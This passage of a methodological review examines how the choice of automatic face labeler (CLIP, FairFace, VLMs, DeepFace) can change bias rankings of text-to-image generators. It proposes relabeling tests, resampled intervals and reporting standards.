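But the leads are small. CLIP gives a lead of 0.027 in one direction, and the other two labelers give leads of 0.020 and 0.036 in the opposite direction. With about 100 pictures for each of eight professions, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 0.02. The labelers do rank the generators differently on these pictures, but a new batch could change the order under any of them. The annotators saw glasses on 63% of SDXL's people and 50% of SANA's, a difference in the same direction as BLIP's and GPT-4o's, but with only 50 pictures from each generator, it could also be due to chance.

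### Age, once a generator has been corrected

EquiSteer brought both generators closer to equal shares of young, middle-aged and elderly people. Here CLIP and GPT-4o disagree about which one ended up less biased:

| Age gap | SDXL, original | SANA, original | SDXL, EquiSteer | SANA, EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.274 | 0.382 | **0.160** | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o | 0.263 | 0.394 | 0.074 | **0.103** |

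CLIP's recall for young people is only about 0.5 on both generators. If it labels the other half as middle-aged, a perfectly balanced generator would appear to draw 17% young, 50% middle-aged and 33% elderly people, a gap of 0.111. That is larger than either gap GPT-4o measured after the correction. CLIP's errors mattered less for the original generators, whose gaps were much larger and further apart.

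The 600 human-labeled pictures did not include any for age, so they can't be used to check GPT-4o's age labels. Its record on gender, race and eyeglasses is little help in judging how it separates young from middle-aged people.

On the other four attributes, CLIP and GPT-4o labels give the same ranking of the corrected generators. SDXL is now more biased than SANA on gender, and SANA is more biased on race, body type and eyeglasses. Across the original and corrected generators, the two labelers give the same result in eight of ten comparisons between SDXL and SANA.

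The CLIP and GPT-4o results agree much less on how well EquiSteer works. On race, the gap for SDXL falls by 35% when measured with CLIP and 65% with GPT-4o, and the gap for SANA falls by 41% and 59%. Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that their CLIP results are conservative, with an equal or larger improvement under GPT-4o on every attribute. This is true except for age on SANA, where the improvement is 76% with CLIP and 74% with GPT-4o.

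### Correct according to whom?

The two annotators gave the same race label to 78.7% of SDXL's pictures and 80.0% of SANA's. Their kappas were 0.71 and 0.73, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. They still disagreed often enough to limit how well any labeler can match them both.

When two people label a picture differently, a labeler can match at most one of them. The two people agreed on 78.7% of the SDXL pictures, so the highest possible average agreement with them is halfway between 78.7% and 100%, or 89.4%. GPT-4o averaged 88.9%. On SANA it averaged 90.6%, slightly above the limit of 90.0%, presumably because each comparison leaves out different "uncertain" pictures. Comparing a better race labeler with these two people could therefore hardly show that it was better than GPT-4o.

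When the two annotators disagreed, GPT-4o's labels matched the first annotator's more often than the second's. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o matched only the first annotator on about 16% of SDXL's pictures and only the second on about 4%. Treating its labels as the truth so largely means preferring one colleague's perception of race to another's, and there is no evidence that the first annotator's perception is closer to what most viewers would see.

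CLIP matched the annotators on only 48% to 55% of the race labels, far below the 79% to 80% they managed with each other, so it is inaccurate whichever annotator's labels are used as the reference. But when a labeler matches people about as often as they match each other, whether its labels are correct depends on whose labels are used as the reference.

Gaintseva and colleagues report only the average over the two annotators, so we can't tell whether the ranking is the same with each annotator's labels. SDXL and SANA are only 0.006 apart, so a small change in the labels could reverse their order. If both annotators had labeled just one of SANA's roughly 33 White faces as Indian, SANA's gap would have fallen by 0.008 and it would have ranked as less biased than SDXL.

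### Three labelers on the same 3,200 pictures

Onoda and colleagues scored everything with three labelers (CLIP, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace) to avoid relying on one. They were testing MultiMaxPO, which trains a generator to show more variety. It produces a batch of pictures for each prompt, scores every picture for each race with CLIP, and rewards those that are the clearest example of some race within a smaller set. The main test used 200 occupation prompts with 16 pictures each.

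The labelers often disagreed about race. On pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the kappa between any two labelers was between 0.37 and 0.45. If the class shares were like those FairFace measured, two labelers gave the same label to about 62% to 67% of the pictures. After MultiMaxPO training, the kappas were between 0.49 and 0.56, so training on CLIP's scores did not make the labelers disagree more.

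Agreement depends heavily on the class. All three labelers agreed on 53% to 80% of the faces that FairFace labeled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labeled Indian or Latino. FairFace put about 30% of the original generator's faces in those two classes, so it gave more than a fifth of that generator's faces an Indian or Latino label that at least one other labeler did not give.

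Even so, the ranking of the two generators doesn't change. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a higher (less biased) Fairness Score than FLUX.1-dev with all three labelers, whether the score covers race, gender, or the ten combinations of the two.

Different labelers give the same model different scores, which is at least as serious a problem for anyone judging an improvement. Switching from the VLM to FairFace raises the original Stable Diffusion's race score by 0.21, more than the 0.06 to 0.10 gained with the strongest competing training method in the study.

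The original Stable Diffusion scores almost perfectly for gender balance with CLIP (0.986) and the VLM (0.994), but only 0.823 with FairFace. These scores correspond to a gender split of about 51% to 49% with CLIP and the VLM, and 59% to 41% with FairFace. FairFace found no face in 4.4% of the pictures, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it. On FLUX.1-dev, CLIP and FairFace assigned the same gender to about 98% of the pictures. Classifiers that agree closely on one generator can therefore disagree on another, even about gender, the easiest attribute.

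### Ranking six versions of one generator

The same three labelers also scored several ways of making Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium less biased. FairImagen and Weak Guidance change how the generator works without retraining it. Two others use GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, either scoring each picture on its own or giving more reward to races that are rare in the batch. These are the Fairness Scores for race:

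| Version | CLIP | VLM | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| FairImagen | 0.446 | 0.320 | 0.516 |
| GRPO, single pictures | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| GRPO, rare races | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

CLIP and FairFace rank all six in the same order. The VLM's ranking differs from theirs on two of the 15 pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Both pairs include the single-picture version of GRPO, which CLIP and FairFace place above FairImagen by only 0.004 and 0.005.

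Differences that small are probably noise. In the single-picture version of the gender training, the rewards canceled out exactly, so the training left the generator unchanged, but its gender scores still differed from the original's by 0.001 to 0.006.

The order is less stable when the wording of the prompt changes. Onoda and colleagues repeated the race test with three other templates. For "a professional headshot of" and "a portrait of", MultiMaxPO came first with every labeler. For "a candid photo of a [occupation] at work", it did not:

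| Candid photos | CLIP | VLM | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.525 | 0.386 | 0.558 |
| GRPO, single pictures | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.554 |
| GRPO, rare races | **0.563** | 0.449 | 0.585 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.555 | **0.541** | **0.667** |

MultiMaxPO ranks third of four with CLIP but first by a clear margin with the other two classifiers. CLIP's order agrees with FairFace's on three pairs and disagrees on three, so Kendall's tau is 0. CLIP's top three are within 0.008 of each other and each row comes from a single training run, so CLIP probably cannot separate them.

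MultiMaxPO loses its lead only when CLIP does the labeling, which is surprising because CLIP also supplied its training reward. Candid pictures show more of the workplace and less of the face, which affects CLIP more than FairFace because FairFace processes only a crop of the face. This could explain the result, but the study does not test it.

The expected kind of error does show up when the training itself is varied. The number k is how many pictures compete in a set during training. With k = 1 there is no competition, and with k = 5 a set is just large enough to contain all five races:

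| Labeler | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (training reward) | 0.440 | 0.575 | 0.664 | 0.683 | **0.703** |
| VLM | 0.275 | 0.571 | **0.642** | 0.635 | 0.629 |
| FairFace | 0.517 | 0.683 | **0.773** | 0.759 | 0.759 |

All three scores rise up to k = 5, the value Onoda and colleagues chose. Between k = 5 and k = 13, the CLIP score rises by another 0.039, while the VLM and FairFace scores drop by about 0.014. Repeated runs at k = 5 vary by about 0.015, so the VLM and FairFace scores have leveled off. Someone choosing k by the CLIP score would pick 13 and believe the generator was still improving.

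FairFace's shares also help check the earlier worry that a generator trained with CLIP might simply draw White people whom CLIP labels Latino. White and Latino faces together make up 80% of the original generator's output and 58% after MultiMaxPO training. When the two classes are merged, training still raises the Fairness Score from 0.26 to 0.56, and all six versions rank in the same order as with five classes. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on how a labeler separates White from Latino faces.

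The researchers also rescored only the pictures on which all three labelers agreed. MultiMaxPO again did best, with 0.695 against 0.404 for the rare-race version of GRPO and 0.284 for the original. This supports the claim that the gain does not come from disputed pictures, but the scores are hard to interpret because keeping only agreed labels removes most Indian and Latino faces, which changes the mix being measured. It also reverses the order of two versions. Single-picture GRPO scores above the original with CLIP and FairFace on the full set, but below it on the agreed pictures (0.251).

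### Why another test found almost perfect agreement

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön ran FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace on pictures of groups, after publishing a test of the same labelers on portraits earlier that year. They asked FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept the pictures in which a detector found the right number of faces, which gave them 1,832 cropped faces.

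| Labeler | Race accuracy | No usable race label | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

The labelers' agreement was 0.94 for both race and gender on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two labelers. The kappa between any two labelers was at least 0.85. For race, that is about twice the kappa Onoda and colleagues measured between their labelers.

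The biggest difference is probably the class list. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used only White, Black, Asian and Indian, and dropped Latino and Middle Eastern because labelers confuse them too often. CLIP's most common error in the other studies was labeling White faces as Latino, which is impossible without a Latino class. CLIP's accuracy on race was 84.8% in the six-class portrait test by Sambandham and Schön and 95.3% with four classes. FairFace's accuracy rose by only three points, from 92.8%. The two tests also used different pictures, so the comparison is rough.

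When FairFace or DeepFace assigned a face to one of the dropped classes, the study recorded no usable label. Those cases probably count as errors in the accuracy figures but not in the agreement figures. That would explain how DeepFace can have a wrong or missing label for 12% of the faces and still agree so well with the other classifiers.

The prompt also affects how often labelers agree. A generator asked for Black women will draw people whom almost anyone would label as Black women, but a neutral prompt also produces faces that aren't typical of any group. This is probably why the three labelers in Onoda and colleagues' study agreed on no more than 80% of the White, Black and Asian faces. The missing Latino class cannot fully explain the disagreement on those faces.

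The equal group sizes in the 0.94 test have a smaller effect. For the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when one class dominates, because chance agreement is higher. But if two labelers agree on 80% of the pictures, kappa falls only from 0.73 with four equal classes to 0.67 with shares like those of the original Stable Diffusion.

An agreement of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that labelers can classify a clear face from one of four groups, but much weaker evidence that they can classify the pictures a bias study has to count. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön then measured bias with FairFace alone, using occupation prompts that named no demographic. The most common race made up 81% of FLUX.1-dev's faces and 71% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's. Onoda and colleagues found the same order with the Medium version, which is encouraging, but FairFace's accuracy on pictures from these neutral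 prompts remains untested.

In an online survey for the same study, 65 raters compared pairs of group pictures, without race labels, and chose the one with the more diverse people. They preferred the new method's picture 88% to 90% of the time, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.73. The differences were large, so raters would probably agree less about two similar generators. The question also captures only the variety within one picture. The method that came closest to equal race shares across all pictures lost to the new one in 90% of the judgments, because it tended to give everyone in a picture the same race.

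### Commercial generators

The comparisons so far all involve open models. No tests appear to have used several labelers on the same pictures from commercial generators, although single-labeler audits exist. In one of these, Balestrio generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in late January 2026, and used DeepFace to label gender and race. The prompts were as neutral as possible: "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each followed by "photorealistic".

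Gemini's pictures were 93.7% women and GPT Image's were 70.6% men. Averaged over the four prompts, the gender parity gap is 0.44 for Gemini and 0.32 for GPT Image. A labeler that misses one gender more often than the other could reverse this ranking, because such errors distort comparisons most when the generators skew in opposite directions. If DeepFace's labels are right and another labeler recognizes 80% of the women and 98% of the men, the gaps measured with that second labeler would be 0.25 for Gemini and 0.29 for GPT Image, and Gemini would rank as less biased. Face++ and MiVOLO had recalls close to these on Lyu and colleagues' pictures, though photorealistic portraits like Balestrio's are probably easier to label.

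DeepFace labeled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT Image's as White, so the two generators are practically tied on race. A classifier that labeled White faces the way CLIP did in SDXL and SANA images could make both generators look far more diverse, and we can't predict which would rank as more diverse.

Skin tone separates GPT Image from Gemini better than race labels do. Balestrio corrected each picture for lighting, measured the color of the facial skin, and matched it to the ten-step Monk scale, where 10 is darkest. GPT Image averaged around 3.5 on every prompt, while Gemini's averages ran from about 4.2 to 5.1. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also measured skin tone alongside race labels, for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and two open models, to catch differences that race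 counts miss.

Measuring skin color avoids the dispute over where to draw the line between Latino and White, but it has its own errors. Balestrio noticed that the generators often gave women blush and warm makeup, which makes the measured skin darker, and lit men more coolly. Gemini drew mostly women and GPT Image mostly men, so makeup may explain part of the difference in measured skin tone between them.

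## Testing a ranking with several labelers and reporting the result

Researchers found plain CLIP's reversal on gender and the reversal on eyeglasses only because they had run several labelers on the same pictures. Anyone who ranks generators can do the same before publishing a ranking. Relabeling takes little compute compared with generating the pictures, and it often leaves most of the ranking unchanged.

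### The relabeling test

1. Generate the same number of pictures per prompt with every generator and save them all, so that every labeler gets the same files.
2. Choose at least two labelers of different kinds, such as FairFace and a general-purpose VLM. Draw a random subset of each generator's pictures for people to label.
3. Settle on one list of classes and one rule for unusable pictures, and apply both to every labeler.
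4. Score every generator with every labeler.
5. Resample the prompts to get an interval for the difference between each pair of generators, separately for each labeler.
6. Compare the rankings pair by pair.
7. Settle the disputed pairs with human labels.

Researchers should make the choices in the first three steps before seeing any scores, because otherwise they can drop whichever labeler disagrees. They can also set a minimum recall in advance, such as 80% for every class, and exclude any labeler that falls below it on the human-labeled subset. This rule would exclude CLIP from most race rankings because CLIP misses so many White faces. When a labeler performs that poorly, its disagreement is weak evidence about the ranking.

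Every labeler needs to rate the same pictures, because a new batch can reverse the order of two generators even when the labeler stays the same. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four generators on 1,831 scenes whose prompts left out an attribute that a stereotype would supply, such as the gender of a mover. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL rated each picture from 0 to 5, with higher scores meaning more stereotyped. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. But another run of Stable Diffusion 3 on the same prompts, with different random seeds, averaged 3.15, which would put it just below Nano Banana 2.

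Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions. If the missing pictures had averaged more than about 3.4, the model would have scored above both runs of Stable Diffusion 3. That is quite possible, since OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 on nearly the full set. A study should log failed requests and compare two generators only on prompts for which both returned pictures.

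Researchers should also choose the prompts without using any of the generators being ranked. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes because the pictures from Qwen-Image, one of the four generators, leaned toward the stereotype. This suits their main purpose, studying scenes with a strong default, but it tends to raise Qwen-Image's score relative to the other three.

The rule for handling unusable pictures can matter as much as the choice of labeler. Dai and colleagues also asked two VLMs whether each of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotyped attribute, the other attribute, or neither. Qwen3-VL chose the stereotype for 52.5% of the pictures and GPT-5.4 for only 37.0%. Most of this difference arises because Qwen3-VL answered "neither" for about 42% of the pictures and GPT-5.4 for about 60%. When those pictures are excluded, both models chose the stereotype for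 91% of the rest.

A simple rule for all labelers is to have people or a single detector decide which pictures are usable, and then have every labeler label each of those. If a labeler leaves any blank, the study can calculate the gender score twice, first counting all the blanks as men and then counting them all as women. If the ranking is the same both times, it does not depend on the blanks.

### Intervals for differences

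Suppose a study has 100 prompts. A program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, so some prompts come up several times and others not at all. It then recalculates every score and difference using every generator's pictures for the drawn prompts and all the labels of each picture. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the values for each difference form its interval.

Resampling whole prompts shows whether the ranking would hold for other prompts of the same sort, which is what matters to most readers. It also keeps each prompt's score fixed, so when a bias score averages absolute values over prompts, resampling does not add the noise that Lum and colleagues warned about. Chance imbalances in the original pictures remain, so every generator needs the same number of usable pictures per prompt.

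Keeping each picture's labels together makes it possible to compute an interval for the change in the result from one labeler to another. Both labelers label the same pictures, so most of the random variation in what the generators drew cancels out. This interval can be much narrower than the interval for either labeler's result.

With many generators, some pairs will seem to differ by chance. Eight generators make 28 pairs, and 95% intervals would wrongly exclude zero for one or two of them on average, even if all eight were equally biased. Dividing 5% by 28 gives 99.8% intervals, which are wide enough to make this unlikely. Using several labelers doesn't require wider intervals if a pair counts as ordered only when every labeler gives the same order with an interval that excludes zero, because adding a labeler can then only make the test stricter.

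### Four generators and three labelers

The table below gives invented gender parity gaps for four generators that all draw more men than women. A higher gap means more bias. The last column gives the difference between B and C with its 95% interval.

| Labeler | A | B | C | D | B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) |
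| VLM | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

FairFace and the VLM both give the order A, B, C, D, so Kendall's tau between them is 1. CLIP swaps B and C, so its tau with FairFace is 0.67.

Tau does not show which pair of generators changed order. It would also be 0.67 if CLIP had swapped C and D, and that swap would matter far more to a buyer looking for the least biased generator. A study should therefore name the pairs whose order changes.

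Suppose the intervals for the other five pairs exclude zero under all three labelers. The defensible result is then that A is more biased than B and C, D is the least biased, and the order of B and C is unknown. This partial ranking is enough for the buyer to choose D, but someone who can only choose between B and C should decide on other grounds, such as price. Two of the labelers show a clear difference between B and C, but in opposite directions, so leaving them unordered does not mean that they are equally biased.

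Averaging the three labelers would hide their disagreement. On average, B is ahead of C by 0.01, which looks like a near tie, but B's lead ranges from −0.04 to 0.05 across the individual labelers. The average also depends on which labelers are included. If the study added a second version of CLIP that gave the same scores as the first, B would average 0.190 and C 0.193, and the order would flip without any new information about either generator.

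A majority vote has the same weakness. It would place B above C by two votes to one, but adding a second CLIP labeler would make it a tie.

### Settling B and C

With two classes, a score can change between labelers only because of pictures they label differently. B's gap is 0.22 under FairFace and 0.15 under CLIP, so the two labelers must disagree on at least 7% of B's pictures, or at least 140 if there are 2,000. People could label all the disputed pictures to show which labeler is closer to human perception on them.

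This does not catch the mistakes that both labelers make, so the study still needs the random subset, which must be larger when the difference is smaller. Estimating the human-perceived difference between B and C to within 0.05 takes human labels for about 630 randomly chosen pictures per generator if the estimate uses only those labels, or about 150 if it uses them to correct a labeler that is right 95% of the time. Estimating it to within 0.02 takes about 4,000 and 950, respectively. These figures apply to the pictures the study already has, and a claim about other prompts needs wider intervals.

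If the human labels show a clear difference between B and C, researchers can rank them. Otherwise, their order remains unresolved. Labeling a thousand more pictures to rank two generators that differ by 0.02 is rarely worthwhile.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three labelers each have a 20% chance of putting a certain pair of generators in the wrong order, and neither order was more likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all three agree, there is a 98% chance that they are right. If two of them always err together, the chance falls to 94%. If all three always err together, it is 80%, the same as for one labeler.

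In the example, the tau of 1 between FairFace and the VLM is weaker evidence if the VLM learned from FairFace's photographs. One such VLM is the InternVL labeler that *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced and its successor, *BiasIG*, also uses. Chen and colleagues trained their classifier, SpaFreq, on FairFace's photographs too, along with the similar UTKFace dataset and about 20,000 generated portraits. Three VLMs voted on the training labels, and people decided the unclear cases. SpaFreq could therefore share errors with both FairFace and a VLM, the two most obvious choices for a second opinion.

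Labelers with different network designs may still make the same errors, because errors also depend on the training pictures. When Chen and colleagues trained SpaFreq only on FairFace's photographs, its gender accuracy on generated pictures was 87.2%, compared with 97.9% when they trained the same network on the mixed set.

The human-labeled subset can show how often two labelers are wrong on the same pictures. If each is wrong on 20 of 200 pictures, both would be wrong on about two if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 12, their agreement adds little evidence that a label is correct. Some overlap is normal, because a blurred or ambiguous face is hard for any labeler.

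Rescoring with an independent labeler can also weaken the evidence for an improvement. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rewrite prompts to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotyped, then used the same VLM to score the results. Rewriting with information about the relevant stereotype raised a combined score for bias and prompt fidelity by 8.6 points. They then rescored 297 of the 1,831 scenes with a VLM not otherwise used in the project. The pictures were still less stereotyped on average, but the combined score no longer improved significantly. The smaller sample may partly explain this, so the result weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it.

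### Do recent rankings pass?

Five recent papers rank several generators, and none of them repeats its ranking with another labeler:

| | Generators | Labeler for the ranking | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | 4 | DeepFace | 50 pictures, all generators pooled |
| Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FAIntbench* | 7 | CLIP with adjustments | 265 prompts, two generators |
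| *BiasIG* | 8 | InternVL trained on FairFace | 1,000 pictures, pooled |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | SpaFreq | 518 pictures, pooled |
| Dai and colleagues | 4 | Qwen3-VL | 100 scenes, three pictures each |

Gupta and Brown acknowledge that their check is weak. One of them labeled 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48, an accuracy of 96% (95% interval roughly 87% to 99%). They argue that this is enough for their main finding, that 76.4% of the pictures show men, because only a classifier error of "implausible magnitude" could explain it.

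They are right about that finding. If the true share of men were 50%, DeepFace would have to label more than half of all women as men. It would then be wrong on about 26% of the pictures, or 13 of the 50 checked, but the check found only two errors. Even if 13% of the pictures were wrong, the upper end of the interval, and every error were a woman labeled as a man, the true share of men would still be 63%.

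The same argument is weaker for the second finding, that men appear in 57.6% of the pictures for historically female occupations. If DeepFace labeled women as men in 7.6% of those pictures, the true share would be 50%, and the check cannot rule out an error of that size.

A low pooled error rate does not guarantee that the models are ranked correctly. The measured shares of men are 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3. If DeepFace labeled women as men in 12% of SDXL's pictures but in only 1% of the others', the pooled error rate would be just under 4%, which is consistent with two disagreements in 50. But SDXL's true share would then be 69.0%, and it would move from the highest share of men to the lowest, just below Stable Diffusion 3 at 69.1%.

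There is no evidence that this happened, but there are reasons to check. Gupta and Brown generated SDXL's pictures at 512 × 512 pixels, while *FAIntbench* ran it at 1024 × 1024, and the lower resolution may well make its faces harder to classify. DeepFace also labeled every picture, even when it found no face, and Lyu and colleagues found unusable pictures more than twice as often in SDXL's output as in Stable Diffusion 3's. The 50-picture check included only 12 or 13 pictures per model, so it could easily miss such a difference. It would take a large error to erase SDXL's lead of 10.9 points over Stable Diffusion 3, but a smaller one could erase its lead of 4.0 points over Stable Diffusion 1.5.

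Their significance tests treat the 2,000 pictures from each model as independent, although the pictures cover only 20 occupations. From the older versions to Stable Diffusion 3, the share of men among teachers drops from at least 76% to 45%, while among pilots it rises from at most 88% to 98%. Because occupations change so differently, a different set of 20 could give a noticeably different average. Resampling occupations would account for this variation.

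Chen and colleagues use a better labeler, SpaFreq, and test it better. Its training data includes generated portraits, which should help it with the styles it has to label. On 518 test pictures, it was right 97.9% of the time for gender, 95.4% for age and 92.3% for race. The paper reports only these pooled figures. With only about 65 test pictures per generator, race accuracy for any one generator would be uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

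The paper also reports that FairFace was 92.1% accurate for gender, 93.1% for age and 90.9% for race on the same 518 pictures. The study had therefore already run FairFace and found it nearly as accurate as its chosen classifier on two of the three attributes. It could easily have tested the ranking by scoring the eight generators with FairFace too, provided it mapped FairFace's classes to its own five.

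Instead, Chen and colleagues tested how their score responds to its settings. One part of the score is the tenth percentile of nine results on loaded prompts, one for each trigger word such as "poor" or "successful". The generators keep the same order on this part at the fifth and twentieth percentiles, but all three versions rely on SpaFreq's labels. The published values also contain an error. For four of the eight generators, the fifth percentile is higher than the tenth, which is impossible if both come from the same nine results.

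The paper also uses SpaFreq's labels for both the reward in its method of making Stable Diffusion 3.5 less biased and the fairness score, which improved from 0.521 to 0.677. The score is therefore not independent of the reward, although the paper calls it an "external" check that the generator had not learned to exploit the reward.

### A benchmark that changed its labeler

*FAIntbench*, *BIGbench* and *BiasIG* are successive benchmarks from overlapping teams. *FAIntbench* labeled images with CLIP, adjusting its probabilities where it tended to err, such as on wrinkled faces. The adjustments raised CLIP's accuracy from 53.9% to 76.2% on race and from 40.9% to 85.3% on age. The paper compared the accuracy of this labeler with that of plain CLIP and BLIP-2, but didn't compare how the three would rank the generators.

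Some of the paper's generators score too close together to rank. On neutral prompts, the seven scores run from 0.849 to 0.876 (higher is less biased), and second through fourth place are within 0.0003 of one another. The text describes PixArt as the most biased, but Playground scores slightly lower in the table. People labeled pictures from only two of the seven generators, so their labels could confirm the order of at most one of the 21 pairs. The scores from those labels differed from CLIP's by 6.8% on average. On a score of 0.87, that is about 0.06, more than twice the gap between first and last place, though an error shared by all seven generators would not change their order.

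*BIGbench* then tested the same seven generators and one more with its new labeler. On neutral prompts, the order of the seven stayed fairly similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71. A second score measures how often a generator draws the attribute named in the prompt, as in "an African nurse". On that score, PixArt moved from last place to first, and Stable Cascade moved from second place to last. The old and new rankings on this score agree on nine pairs of generators and disagree on 12, for a tau of −0.14.

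The labeler may explain much of this, because the second score counts every labeling error as a failure by the generator. The labeler identifies race correctly 76% of the time, so even a generator that always drew the requested race would score only about 0.76. But the new benchmark also used different prompts, eight pictures per prompt instead of 800, and four race classes instead of five. Readers can't tell from the two papers how much each change contributed. Running the new labeler on a sample of the old pictures would have shown how much the labeler mattered.

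### One good labeler and the cost of a second

One labeler is enough if people have labeled enough of each generator's own pictures to measure the labeler's errors on them. Researchers can then use the human labels to settle any dispute, so a second labeler adds little and, if it is worse, causes confusion.

Published checks rarely meet that standard because they pool the generators, which can hide a labeler that errs more on one generator than on another. A second labeler may reveal this problem without human labels, and it shows which pairs most need them. It cannot replace the human-labeled subset, since two labelers can agree and both be wrong.

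Machine labeling is cheap and fast. Dai and colleagues paid about $20 to have GPT-5.4 label their roughly 16,500 benchmark pictures. Generating those pictures took 220 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about 48 seconds each. *FAIntbench* produced almost 15 million pictures and labeled about 16 a second on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, relabeling 20 pictures per prompt from each generator would take under seven hours.

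Labeling by hand takes longer than running a classifier but is still practical. At ten seconds a picture, one person can label 200 pictures from each of four generators in a little over two hours. A second annotator doubles the total labeling time but is worth adding for race, because one person's labels may not match most viewers' perceptions.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a ranking or repeat it with another labeler:

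- The labeler's exact version and settings, with the full wording of its questions or descriptions. *FAIntbench* says that it adjusts CLIP's probabilities above and below a threshold, but the paper does not give the threshold or the adjustments, so a reader has to look for them in the code.
- The label mapping, meaning how the study turned the labeler's classes into the ones it scored. Chen and colleagues merge Middle Eastern and Latino faces into "Others" because annotators agreed least on them. *FAIntbench* counts West Asians and southern Europeans as Latino. Race scores from the two papers therefore measure different things.
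- The face detector, its confidence threshold and its rule for pictures with several people. These determine which pictures get a label.
- The discard rate for each generator, with failed requests listed separately. *BiasIG* drops pictures that its labeler twice fails to recognize but does not say how many each generator lost. Dai and colleagues do report the share of pictures returned, which is how a reader can see that Nano Banana 2's score rests on fewer prompts.
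- Recall for each class and each generator, with the number of human labels behind it. A pooled accuracy cannot show whether the labeler errs more on one generator, which is the kind of error most likely to change the order.
- The full table of scores for every generator under every labeler, including the labelers that disagree, and the direction of the scale. A caption in *BIGbench* says that lower scores mean less bias, while its text says the opposite. Anyone who relied on the caption would read the ranking upside down.
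- Intervals for the differences between generators, with a note on whether the study resampled prompts or pictures. Separate intervals for two scores can overlap even when the difference between them is clear, because both generators answered the same prompts.
- The pictures themselves, with each labeler's label for every picture. Dai and colleagues release their pictures and scores under a noncommercial research license. Gupta and Brown withhold theirs to prevent misuse and publish the code and settings instead. That allows others to generate similar pictures with open models, but a company can change or withdraw a commercial generator, and then only the saved pictures allow anyone to test the ranking with a new labeler.
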